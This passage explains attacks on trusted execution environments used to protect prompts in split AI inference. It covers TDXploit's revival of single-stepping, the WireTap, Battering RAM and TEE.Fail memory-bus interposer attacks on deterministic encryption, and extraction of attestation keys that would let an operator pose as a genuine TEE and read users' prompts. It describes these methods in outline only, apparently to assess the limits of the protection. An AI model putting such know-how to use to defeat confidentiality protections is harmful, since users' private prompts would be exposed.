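Some attacks defeat protections that manufacturers do intend to provide. Intel added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a TEE after each instruction to follow its progress, but *TDXploit* revived the technique with an accuracy above 99.99%. According to Google's 2026 review of TDX 1.5, earlier reviews also found vulnerabilities in TDX. Software updates can repair flaws like these.

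Physical attacks are harder to fix. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail, all published in 2025, used inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.Fail on the DDR5 memory of current servers. All three exploited deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat models.

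TEE.Fail also extracted keys used for attestation. An operator with such a key could pass off an ordinary program as a genuine TEE, and users would send it their prompts directly. Masking would not protect the prompts, because the operator would control the software that is supposed to apply the mask.

This exclusion matters more in split inference than in many other uses of TEEs, because the operator may own the building that houses the TEE. Putting the TEE in someone else's data centre would remove that physical access. But with 128 round trips per token, each adding one millisecond of network delay, this would limit a conversation to about eight tokens a second.
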